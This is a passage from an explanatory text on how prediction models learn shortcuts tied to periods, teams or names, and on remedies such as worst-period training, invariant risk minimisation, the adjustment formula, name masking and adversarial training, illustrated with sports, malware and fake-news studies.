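The two alternatives differed more in stability. The standard deviation of the scores across repeated runs rose by 16.7% on average with Cai and Ye's split and by 154% with the random split. Part of this difference arises because the random-split figure includes variation between three random splits as well as between training runs. The random split was more stable for three of the 11 models.

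These results concern only the validation data. They do not justify a random test set, because the test data always came from a later period. Accuracy on a random validation set is also a poor estimate of future accuracy, even if it helps to choose a good model.

Recognising a period also doesn't lower a model's score on a random validation set. Cai and Ye measured accuracy soon after training, when many period patterns still hold. For a club that wants to sign a player, it is more relevant to choose a model by its accuracy on a held-out season, even if that model is somewhat less accurate in next week's forecasts.

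Holding out the oldest data for validation assumes that going back in time changes the data about as much as going forward. This method worked worst for the housing and shopping datasets, whose examples were very unevenly spread over time. It could also fail in sport if a rule change came just before the test season.

Another way to close the gap is to hold out the latest season while choosing the model's settings, then retrain with those settings on all the seasons. Retraining leaves no validation data for deciding when to stop, so the analyst has to reuse the earlier stopping point or estimate a new one.

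### Training on the worst period

Choosing between finished models helps only if one of them avoids the shortcut. Some methods instead change what training minimises. Let R₁(f), R₂(f) and so on be the average error of a model f in each period. With periods of equal size, ordinary training minimises their sum:

R₁(f) + R₂(f) + … + R_E(f)

Worst-period training, which the literature calls group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises only the largest:

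max(R₁(f), R₂(f), …, R_E(f))

Suppose a model can predict a player's actions from the line-up or from the player's own habits, and several teams change their line-ups in season 3:

| Rule | Season 1 error | Season 2 error | Season 3 error | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-up | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Player's habits | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |

Ordinary training selects the line-up rule, while worst-period training selects the rule based on the player's habits. If the line-ups had stayed the same in season 3, the line-up rule would have had an error of 10% every year, and both methods would have selected it.

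A related method, risk extrapolation, adds a penalty for differences in error between periods. It would also favour the player's habits here if the penalty were large enough.

Worst-period training can focus on the wrong period. If one season is harder for every model to predict, training will concentrate on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also warns that error estimates from small groups are noisy. A short period may have the highest error by chance, and the model may then overfit to it.

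### Looking for a rule that is best in every period

*Invariant risk minimisation* looks for a way of describing the inputs that makes the same prediction rule best in every period. It divides the model into a representation Φ, which processes the inputs, and a predictor w, which turns the result into an answer. *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026), a study of drilling equipment, gives the full problem:

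minimise R₁(w∘Φ) + … + R_E(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every period, no other predictor w′ has a lower error with the same Φ

Suppose a model uses frequent long-range shooting to recognise the Warriors, and the best weight for this cue is 0.8 in 2015–16 but 0.1 in 2024–25. No single weight is best in both seasons, so Φ has to leave the cue out. If another cue, independent of the first, has a best weight of 0.5 in both seasons, Φ can include it.

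This problem is hard to solve exactly, because checking each candidate Φ means finding the best predictor in every period. A common approximation multiplies the model's output by a number s and minimises:

sum of errors + λ × sum over periods of (slope of R_e(s × f) at s = 1)²

The slope shows whether making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would reduce the error in that period. If the model relies too heavily on long-range shooting in 2024–25, less confident predictions would reduce the error there, so the slope is not zero and the penalty applies. The number λ scales the penalty.

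All these methods need several periods across which the shortcut varies. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a spurious feature can look invariant if the right factors do not vary across the groups. Treating seasons or months as groups therefore can't separate players from teams if line-ups and coaches stay the same.

The groups can be based on something other than calendar periods. *RiskTraf* (2026), a method for predicting road traffic, notes that invariant training helped little in an earlier benchmark when the groups did not match the shortcuts. It therefore groups traffic data by vehicle speed and how busy the road is. In sport, the data could be grouped by coach, which would separate a team's different systems more directly than grouping by calendar year.

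### Results across several fields

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested 13 training methods on five datasets that change over time. The datasets included versions of the high-school portraits and satellite images described earlier, hospital records, news headlines and the titles of research papers. To apply worst-period and invariant training, the researchers used overlapping windows of time as groups. For example, three-year windows over ten years of data would give eight groups.

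The table shows average scores on later data. They are percentages of correct answers, except for hospital deaths, where the score is AUC multiplied by 100.

| Task | Ordinary training | Worst-period | Invariant | Best of all methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from school portraits | 79.5 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Land use, from satellite images | 54.1 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 54.1 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 61.3 | 56.1 | 56.5 | 66.4 |
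| Death in hospital | 72.9 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 70.4 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Field of a research paper | 45.9 | 39.1 | 35.8 | 50.4 |

No method was consistently better than ordinary training, and none was best on more than two of the six tasks. Worst-period and invariant training did clearly better only at predicting deaths in hospital, by about 4 points. Even that gain may be due to chance, because the score from ordinary training had a standard deviation of 9 points across three runs.

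These results don't show that the methods fail to remove shortcuts. Some of the drop in accuracy on later data probably came from real changes, which no method could have learned from the past. Yao and colleagues also chose each method's settings using a random sample from the training periods, which may have favoured settings that left shortcuts in place, such as a small λ.

Later comparisons match the results in *Wild-Time*. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) tested worst-period training, invariant training and several other methods on four of the same datasets, and again none was consistently best. Rubachev and colleagues divided the training data for their industrial tasks into nine blocks of time and trained a network to represent all the blocks similarly. This network did no better on later data than a plain one.

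Jeong and colleagues applied their simpler method, which gives past periods different weights, to models already trained on the school portraits. Accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.0% for ordinary training and from 78.0% to 80.2% for invariant training, but was almost unchanged for worst-period training (76.4% and 76.2%). These results come from only one dataset, and the scores again varied by several points between runs. Weighting recent periods more heavily also doesn't discourage a shortcut that still works in those periods.

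### A more successful case in malware detection

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, report larger and more consistent gains for Android malware. They trained detectors on apps from 2014, treating each month as a period, and tested them on apps from 2015 to June 2025. The full dataset contained 308,637 harmless and 48,707 malicious apps.

TIF trains a network in two stages:

1. The network learns to group apps of the same class around several reference points, because malware comes in many families that don't all look alike. This is a form of *contrastive learning*, which arranges examples so that similar ones are close together. Each month counts equally.
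2. Training continues with the grouping objective applied to all the months together. It also adds a penalty like the one above, to make the same predictor work well in every month.

With DeepDrebin, a neural-network detector that uses the same features as Drebin, TIF raised AUT for 2015 from 0.859 to 0.928. Two other detectors, which used different features, improved from 0.842 to 0.902 and from 0.771 to 0.833. DeepDrebin's gains were smaller in later years. By 2025, its AUT was 0.654 with TIF and 0.616 with ordinary training, so TIF still helped but did not prevent the decline.

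Zheng and colleagues also tested DeepDrebin with only some parts of TIF, which helps to show how much the invariance penalty contributed:

| Test year | Ordinary training | Contrastive learning only | Contrastive learning and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.859 | 0.913 | 0.928 |
| 2018 | 0.726 | 0.750 | 0.794 |
| 2021 | 0.689 | 0.720 | 0.717 |
| 2023 | 0.638 | 0.658 | 0.665 |

In 2015, contrastive learning accounted for 0.054 of the 0.069 gain, so most of the early improvement seems to come from a better representation of the apps. The penalty mattered more in 2018, when it added 0.044, but made almost no difference in 2021.

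TIF may have done better than the methods in *Wild-Time* because malware families become more or less common from month to month, which exposes some unreliable features, and because many malicious apps share lasting behaviour. For example, different families of advertising malware download adverts from a web address and run a background service to display them. But a feature that stayed equally useful throughout 2014 would have looked reliable even if it stopped working in 2015. TIF also improved detection less for families absent from the training data (3.2%) than for families in it (5.8%).

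The evidence for TIF comes from its developers, and a search up to late 2026 found no independent test of it. The broader comparisons did not include TIF, so they don't contradict its results, but they give little reason to expect similar gains in other fields.

### Reusing a held-out period

A held-out period becomes less informative each time researchers use it to make a choice. Suppose an analyst compares 20 football models on one season of 380 matches, and each model's long-run accuracy is 50%. The standard error of each score is about 2.6 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score nearly 55% on average, by luck alone. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller, but the winning score would still be too high.

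More matches from the same season would reduce this error, but they would not make the season more typical. An analyst who repeatedly compares models on that season may choose one whose shortcut happens to suit it, even though the season was never in the training data.

Madaan and colleagues choose settings without using the test period. At each point in time, they check which setting would have worked best for the current period if they had used only earlier models, then use that setting to predict later periods. The best setting can vary widely over time. One of their methods assumes that a model's weights will keep changing in the same direction as they did between the last two periods. For a news summarisation task, they used future data to find how far the weights should have moved. The answer varied from month to month and was sometimes negative, meaning that reversing the latest change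 would have worked better.

An unusual held-out period can mislead researchers even if they use it only once. If an analyst in 2020 had used the Bundesliga matches without spectators to choose between a model with home advantage and one without, the analyst would probably have chosen the one without. That model would then have done worse once home advantage returned. A period that is unusually easy to predict can also hide a problem. In the loan-default data, Rubachev and colleagues found that errors fell over time even as the data moved further from the training period, possibly because the later outcomes were less noisy.

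Walk-forward validation over several seasons makes both problems less likely. With six seasons, an analyst could validate on the fourth and fifth in turn, then choose the model with the best average, after checking that it did not fail badly in either season. The analyst would then retrain that model on the first five seasons and test it once on the sixth. If the analyst changes the model because of a disappointing result, the sixth season has become validation data, and a fair test requires a seventh.

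## Remedy: telling the model who and when, or hiding it

A model that receives no names or dates can often infer them from its other inputs, as the network that recognised NBA teams from movement did. To control this information more directly, researchers can supply the player, team or year as an input, supply it only during training, or try to remove every trace of it from what the model learns.

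### Averaging over teams

Let x be the ordinary inputs, y the answer and z the confound, such as the team. A model trained on x and z estimates P(y | x, z), the probability of each answer for a given input and team. If the team is known when the model is used, that is the prediction. If it is unknown, or the prediction should not depend on it, the *adjustment formula* gives

adjusted P(y | x) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

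The model predicts the answer as if the input came from each team in turn, and the final prediction is the average of these, weighted by each team's share of all the data.

Suppose teams A and B take the same number of shots overall. A takes 90 of every 100 long shots and makes 40% of them, while B takes the other 10 and makes 30%. Long shots go in 39% of the time, but that figure is partly due to the better team taking most of them. The formula weights the teams equally and gives 35%, which is a fairer figure to compare with close shots.

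The formula works only if each kind of input occurs with every value of z, a condition called *overlap*. If B never took a long shot, we could not tell from the data how often B would make one. Clustered data often fail this condition. When x includes the player's name and nobody changes team, the formula needs predictions for each player on teams that player never joined. A model will still produce these predictions, but they come from its assumptions, as in the two-team example. With data from one season, the year has only one value, so the formula changes nothing.

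Overlap can also fail for combinations of inputs. Mahmudlu, Karakuş and colleagues (*What If They Took the Shot?*, 2025) estimate whether one footballer would have been more likely than another to score from the same chance. They warn that two players' records can overlap on each feature but not on combinations of features. For example, a striker may have taken headers and long shots but never a header from long range.

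Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, tested the formula on data where overlap held. Their classifier looked for mentions of drug abuse in medical notes from two sources. In training, 50% of the notes from one source mentioned it and 20% of those from the other, so words that revealed the source helped predict the answer. The researchers added the source as an input during training, then averaged the model's predictions over both sources.

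Giving the model the source lets it account for the difference between 50% and 20%, so it can rely less on words that only identify the source. When drug abuse became more common in the test notes from the second source, the adjusted classifier did better than an ordinary one. With simple word features, the gain was 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When drug abuse became even more concentrated in the first source, the adjusted classifier did worse by 0.01 to 0.02, because it no longer used a shortcut that still worked.

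Researchers don't always know z for their training data. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) predicts z with a separate classifier. In sport, team and date are usually recorded, but they vary too little.

### Players with short records

An identity input also needs enough data about each player or team. *Partial pooling* moves each estimate towards the average of the whole group, and moves it further when the record is short. *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (2026) does this for basketball teams when its database covers only some of their games. The calculation amounts to adding five imaginary wins and five imaginary losses to each record:

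estimated chance of winning = (wins + 5) / (games + 10)

| Record | Raw share of wins | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wins in 4 games | 75% | 57% |
| 30 wins in 40 games | 75% | 70% |
| No games | None | 50% |

The same idea works for players. *Shooting for Fit* (2026), a model of NBA shooting, pulls players' shot patterns towards the league average so that a player with few shots does not get an extreme profile.

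The number of imaginary games can also be estimated from the data. *Context-adjusted Player Evaluation for Twenty20 Cricket* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) estimates the amount of pooling from 2.7 million deliveries bowled since 2005. Its model predicts runs by multiplying an average by separate factors for the year, the ground, the opposing bowler and several aspects of the match situation. Leaving out the bowler's identity worsened the fit about three times as much as leaving out the year. But the bowlers required 7,281 parameters and the years only 68, so the year improved the fit far more per parameter. Two decades of matches let bowlers appear in several years and against many batters, which a single season cannot do.

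Pooled identities do not always improve predictions. Mahmudlu and colleagues trained a model on 25,253 shots from the 2015/16 season in four football leagues and tested it on 10,447 later shots from the same season. Adding the shooter's identity barely improved the predictions, much as names added little to baller2vec. When they compared Olivier Giroud with Jamie Vardy on the same chances, the estimated difference was small relative to its uncertainty, so one season of shots was too little to show which was the better finisher.

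For a player with no record, partial pooling returns the group average. That is a poor estimate if newcomers tend to be weaker than established players, so pooling towards players of similar age and position is better. A neural network has no trained embedding for such a player, so the analyst has to use a generic one, which works well only if the model was also trained with it.

New years are harder to handle because every forecast is for a year outside the training data. A model that estimates a separate effect for each year has no estimate for the next one. The analyst can reuse the latest effect, extend the recent trend, or average the effects of past years. Each option relies on an assumption about the future that the analyst cannot check against the training data.

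### A context input that could not help

Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, show what happens when a context input does not vary in training. They used data from experiments that reduce gene activity in human cells. Their models used each gene product's abundance to predict a score for how strongly it responded. They trained a model on cells measured on day 2 and tested it on the same cell type measured on day 7.

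They measured performance with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. A negative value means the model did worse than that.

| Test | R² without context inputs | R² with context inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same cells, same day | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Different type of cell, same day | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| Same type of cell, day 7 | −0.145 | −0.145 |

The scores are identical because each model trained in only one context. The "day 2" input was always on, so it acted like a constant. The model could not learn the effect of the "day 7" input because it was always off. A basketball model trained only on 2015–16 would gain just as little from an input for the season.

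Training on both days might not have been enough either. In a simple linear model, a context input shifts every prediction by the same amount, but here the relation between abundance and response changed, from a correlation of −0.468 on day 2 to −0.001 on day 7. The model would have needed a separate rule for each day, and abundance would have barely helped it predict the response on day 7.

Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the failure has a deeper cause than missing context. The vanished correlation supports this, but the identical scores do not, because this experiment could not have shown a benefit from context inputs. The original score was also calculated from the difference between day 7 and day 2, which may have inflated the day 2 results. When the researchers built the score from separate gene products, R² on day 2 fell to 0.051, so there was little accuracy left to lose.

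### Learning about names, then dropping them

In fake news detection, the shortcut is often a name. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) studied posts from the Chinese social network Weibo in *Generalizing to the Future*. Of the items that mentioned Donald Trump, 97% were real in 2010–2017 but only 33% in 2018. For the footballer Lionel Messi, the share of real items fell from 100% to 11%. The early figures are based on 29 items about Trump and 8 about Messi, but a detector can learn many such patterns at once.

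Their method, ENDEF, gives these patterns a separate part of the model and then discards that part:

1. A language tool finds the names of people, places and organisations in each item.
2. An entity branch receives only the names and produces a score r_E. The main detector receives the whole text and produces a score r_P. Higher scores mean the item is more likely to be fake.
3. During training, the model combines the two scores into a probability:

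   P(fake) = σ(0.8 × r_P + 0.2 × r_E)

The function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)) turns a score of 0 into 50% and a score of −3.5 into about 3%. Training reduces the error of the combined prediction plus 0.2 times the error of the entity branch alone. When predicting, ENDEF drops the entity branch and uses σ(r_P).

The entity branch is meant to learn which names go with fake news, so that the detector learns from style and content. But the formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a name is the only useful clue in some items, and 3% of those items are fake. If training minimizes both the entity branch's error and the combined error, the entity score and the combined score are both −3.5. The detector's score must then also be −3.5, so it still predicts 3% after ENDEF drops the entity branch.

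Real training usually stops before that point. Once the entity branch has learned a name, less error remains for the detector to reduce, so the detector may learn it less strongly. ENDEF also randomly deletes or hides some words and names during training to discourage reliance on any one of them. Zhu and colleagues do not report how much each part contributed.

They added ENDEF to five existing detectors, trained them on items from 2010 to 2017 and tested them on items from 2018. They also tried the detectors on ten months of data from a working detection system in 2021, for which they could publish only relative changes. The table shows macro-F1.

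| Detector | Weibo 2018, without ENDEF | Weibo 2018, with ENDEF | Relative gain, 2018 | Relative gain, working system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | 0.7172 | 0.7318 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| EANN | 0.7162 | 0.7370 | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| BERT | 0.7601 | 0.7714 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| MDFEND | 0.7051 | 0.7313 | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| BERT-Emo | 0.7586 | 0.7731 | 1.9% | 0.7% |

ENDEF helped every detector, but the gains were modest, and four of the five gains were smaller on the working system. On an English dataset of celebrity news, macro-F1 rose by only 0.001 to 0.011. Zhu and colleagues suggest that names matter less there because the articles are about five times as long and contain more clues besides names.

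Researchers still use ENDEF as a baseline, for example in *Bridging Thoughts and Words* (2025). A more recent method, in *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (2025), also makes its correction only during training, by giving some examples more weight than others. The paper reports better detection of unfamiliar fake news than with earlier methods, but users have to set one of the key proportions in advance.

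*LiveFact* (2026) tests directly whether a model relies on names. It replaces the names in a claim, its evidence and its context, then counts how often the model's verdict changes. The evidence supports the new claim as well as it supported the old one, so a changed verdict suggests that the model relied on what it associated with the original names.

### Masking names in text

A simpler approach is to hide names from the start. Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, tried deleting names, replacing them with general labels such as "person", and replacing people's names with the office they held. Under the last method, "Barack Obama" in 2015 and "Donald Trump" in 2020 both become "President of the United States". This hides the person's identity but keeps their role, which may still be informative.

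The first results column below comes from a detector trained on headlines from 2007 to 2015 and tested on social media posts about COVID-19. The second comes from one trained on headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested on headlines from 2016 to 2018.

| Treatment of names | Accuracy on COVID-19 posts | Accuracy on later headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.530 | 0.639 |
| All names deleted | 0.664 | 0.659 |
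| General labels | 0.680 | 0.639 |
| People replaced by office | 0.689 | 0.664 |
| People replaced by office, other names deleted | 0.669 | 0.671 |

The gain on COVID-19 posts is large, but the topic and format changed along with the date. The second test is better evidence about time, and its largest gain was 0.032. Replacing people's names with their offices did only slightly better than deleting all names, so most of the benefit seems to come from hiding the names. On test data from the same period as the training data, the replacement lowered accuracy by 0.006 to 0.030 in three datasets and raised it by 0.007 in the fourth.

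Removing a company's name from a news story does not always hide its identity, because the products and events described can still identify it. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, removed company names, people, dates and price movements from financial news, then asked models to choose the right company from four in the same sector. Commercial models chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. A smaller open model scored only 32%, so masking that works for one model may fail for another.

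Masking can also remove information that a model needs. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firm that announces 10,000 job cuts. The cuts may be a sign of deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but of careful management at a profitable technology company. With the name and number hidden, the two announcements look the same.

To measure this loss, Wu and colleagues used transcripts of company conference calls held after the language model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised what happened next. The model still predicted credit-rating downgrades better from the original transcripts than from masked ones. About 59% of the loss came from the model rating the same passages differently without the names and numbers. The rest arose because masking removed evidence or changed which passages the model used.

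A change in results after masking is therefore ambiguous. *Transformer-based CoVaR* (2026), a study of risk in the banking system, masked the names of eight banks, which changed the estimates by roughly 12% to 14% but not the overall conclusion. The names may have let the model use information about later events, or they may have helped it interpret the news. Testing on text written after the model was trained, as Wu and colleagues did, helps distinguish between these two explanations.

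### Training an adversary to find the team

In sport, deleting a name hides little if the player's embedding or movements still reveal the team. *Adversarial training* is meant to remove that information from the representation itself. In *The Imposter on the Pitch*, a 2025 study published by the sports data company Hudl, Danesi applied it to passes from five seasons of Serie A, the top Italian football league. Danesi wanted to give each of 1,377 players an embedding that described their passing style but not their team.

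The main task was to work out who made a pass. The model received a description of the pass and the surrounding players, and had to score the real passer above 64 impostors. About 70% of the impostors were teammates in the same role. A second network, the adversary, tried to name the player's team from the embedding alone. Training alternated between two steps:

1. Improve the adversary at naming the team.
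2. Adjust the embeddings and the rest of the main model to reduce

   passer error − 0.2 × adversary's error

Because of the minus sign, the main model's loss falls when the adversary's loss rises. Training should therefore make the main model keep information that helps identify the passer and discard information that identifies the team.

By the end, the model ranked the real passer first about 26% of the time, compared with 1.5% for guessing. The adversary predicted the right team about 15% of the time, compared with 3.6% for guessing among 28 teams. Teammates' embeddings were no more alike on average than those of players on different teams. Danesi concludes that the adversary was largely effective, but 15% is about four times the guessing rate.

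The study also does not report results for a model trained without the adversary, so how much team information the adversary removed is unknown. The model may have learned little about teams from the main task anyway, because knowing a player's team does not help distinguish teammates.

The resulting embeddings were not very useful. The player closest to Amir Rrahmani, a defender, was a goalkeeper. Danesi then used a second model to predict how often each player would complete the same 1.6 million difficult passes. The averages ranged only from 79.5% to 82.1%, and four goalkeepers were among the top 20. The data provider had rated all of these passes below 70%, but every player's average was well above that, so the predictions seem unreliable even apart from the small differences between players.

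Danesi suggests that the adversary removed one of the strongest signals available, and that what remained in isolated passes was too weak to describe individual style. This is plausible, but without a comparison model we can't rule out that the simple inputs alone were responsible.

### Why a weak adversary proves little

An adversary can fail because the information is gone or because that network cannot extract it. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, checked which was true with a new classifier after training had finished. They used three image datasets in which a confound matched the answer in 95% of training examples. In one, a set of chest X-rays, the confound was the patient's sex and the answer was whether there was fluid around the lungs.

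The table shows how often the new classifier correctly identified the confound from the representation, where guessing would score 50%. It also shows each network's AUC, multiplied by 100, on its main task when the confound pointed to the wrong answer in 95% of test cases.

| Dataset | Training | Confound read correctly | Main task, confound reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 80% | 88 |
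| Handwritten digits | Adversary | 59% | 96 |
| Handwritten digits | Rebalanced data | 84% | 97 |
| Chest X-rays | Ordinary | 85% | 46 |
| Chest X-rays | Adversary | 69% | 64 |
| Chest X-rays | Rebalanced data | 67% | 84 |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 84% | 74 |
| Retinal scans | Adversary | 76% | 93 |
| Retinal scans | Rebalanced data | 80% | 90 |

The adversary reduced the information about the confound but never eliminated it. Rebalancing, which repeats the rare examples until every combination is equally common, usually left more of that information, but still did far better than the adversary on chest X-rays and about as well on the other two datasets. As with the probe of H-VAEP's inputs, the model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read.

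Rebalancing, like the adjustment formula, requires overlap. It worked because 5% of the training examples broke the usual pattern. A sports analyst could repeat the games of players who changed teams in the training data, but not if the season had no transfers.

Other methods delete directions from a trained representation, as amnesic probing does. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note that these linear methods are guaranteed to work only against linear probes. Suppose half of team A's players have an embedding value of −2 and half have +2, while all of team B's players have 0. The two teams have the same average, so a method that removes differences between averages would change nothing. Yet a classifier that checks how far the value is from zero would identify every player's team.

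Simai and colleagues propose a nonlinear method that is guaranteed to remove the unwanted attribute under certain assumptions, including perfect reconstruction of the original representation. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, instead remove the attribute gradually and measure how much useful information is lost with it. Less was lost with representations from more capable models, which separated the attribute more cleanly from other information.

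When few players transfer between teams, it may be impossible to separate skill from team effects cleanly. Removing everything that teammates share treats it all as a team effect, even if some of it is skill. In the two-team example, subtracting each team's average would rate A's second player, who produced 10, below B's first player, who produced 8. That ranking is correct if A's system explains the difference between the teams, but wrong if A has better players. Removal therefore picks one of the possible answers without evidence, which leaves the aliasing problem unsolved.

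### Choosing by purpose

When the line-ups are known, it usually makes sense to tell the model who is playing and when, with partial pooling for players with short records. Hiding the team would discard information that is still useful for next week's forecast.

A model that rates individuals should receive both the player and the team, so that analysts can compare players on the same team or average over teams with the adjustment formula. They should do this only for comparisons that player transfers can support, and report a wide range for the rest. Removing the team from the embeddings would give each player a single rating but hide how much it depends on an assumption. *Shooting for Fit* uses a more suitable check, testing whether its predicted teammate effects hold for players who change teams.

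Even a good rating is limited because, as Mahmudlu and colleagues point out, comparing two players on the same recorded shots does not show what would happen if one replaced the other in a match. The new player might move differently, choose other shots and change what teammates do.

Names from the training data are of little use for predictions about new people and years, and they may mislead. It is reasonable to drop them at prediction or mask them, especially if the model can use characteristics known in advance, such as a player's age and position or a politician's office. When some people are familiar and others are new, the analyst can replace names with a generic label in a random share of training examples, so that one model learns to predict with and without names. The best way to decide how much to hide is to test on held-out people and a held-out year.
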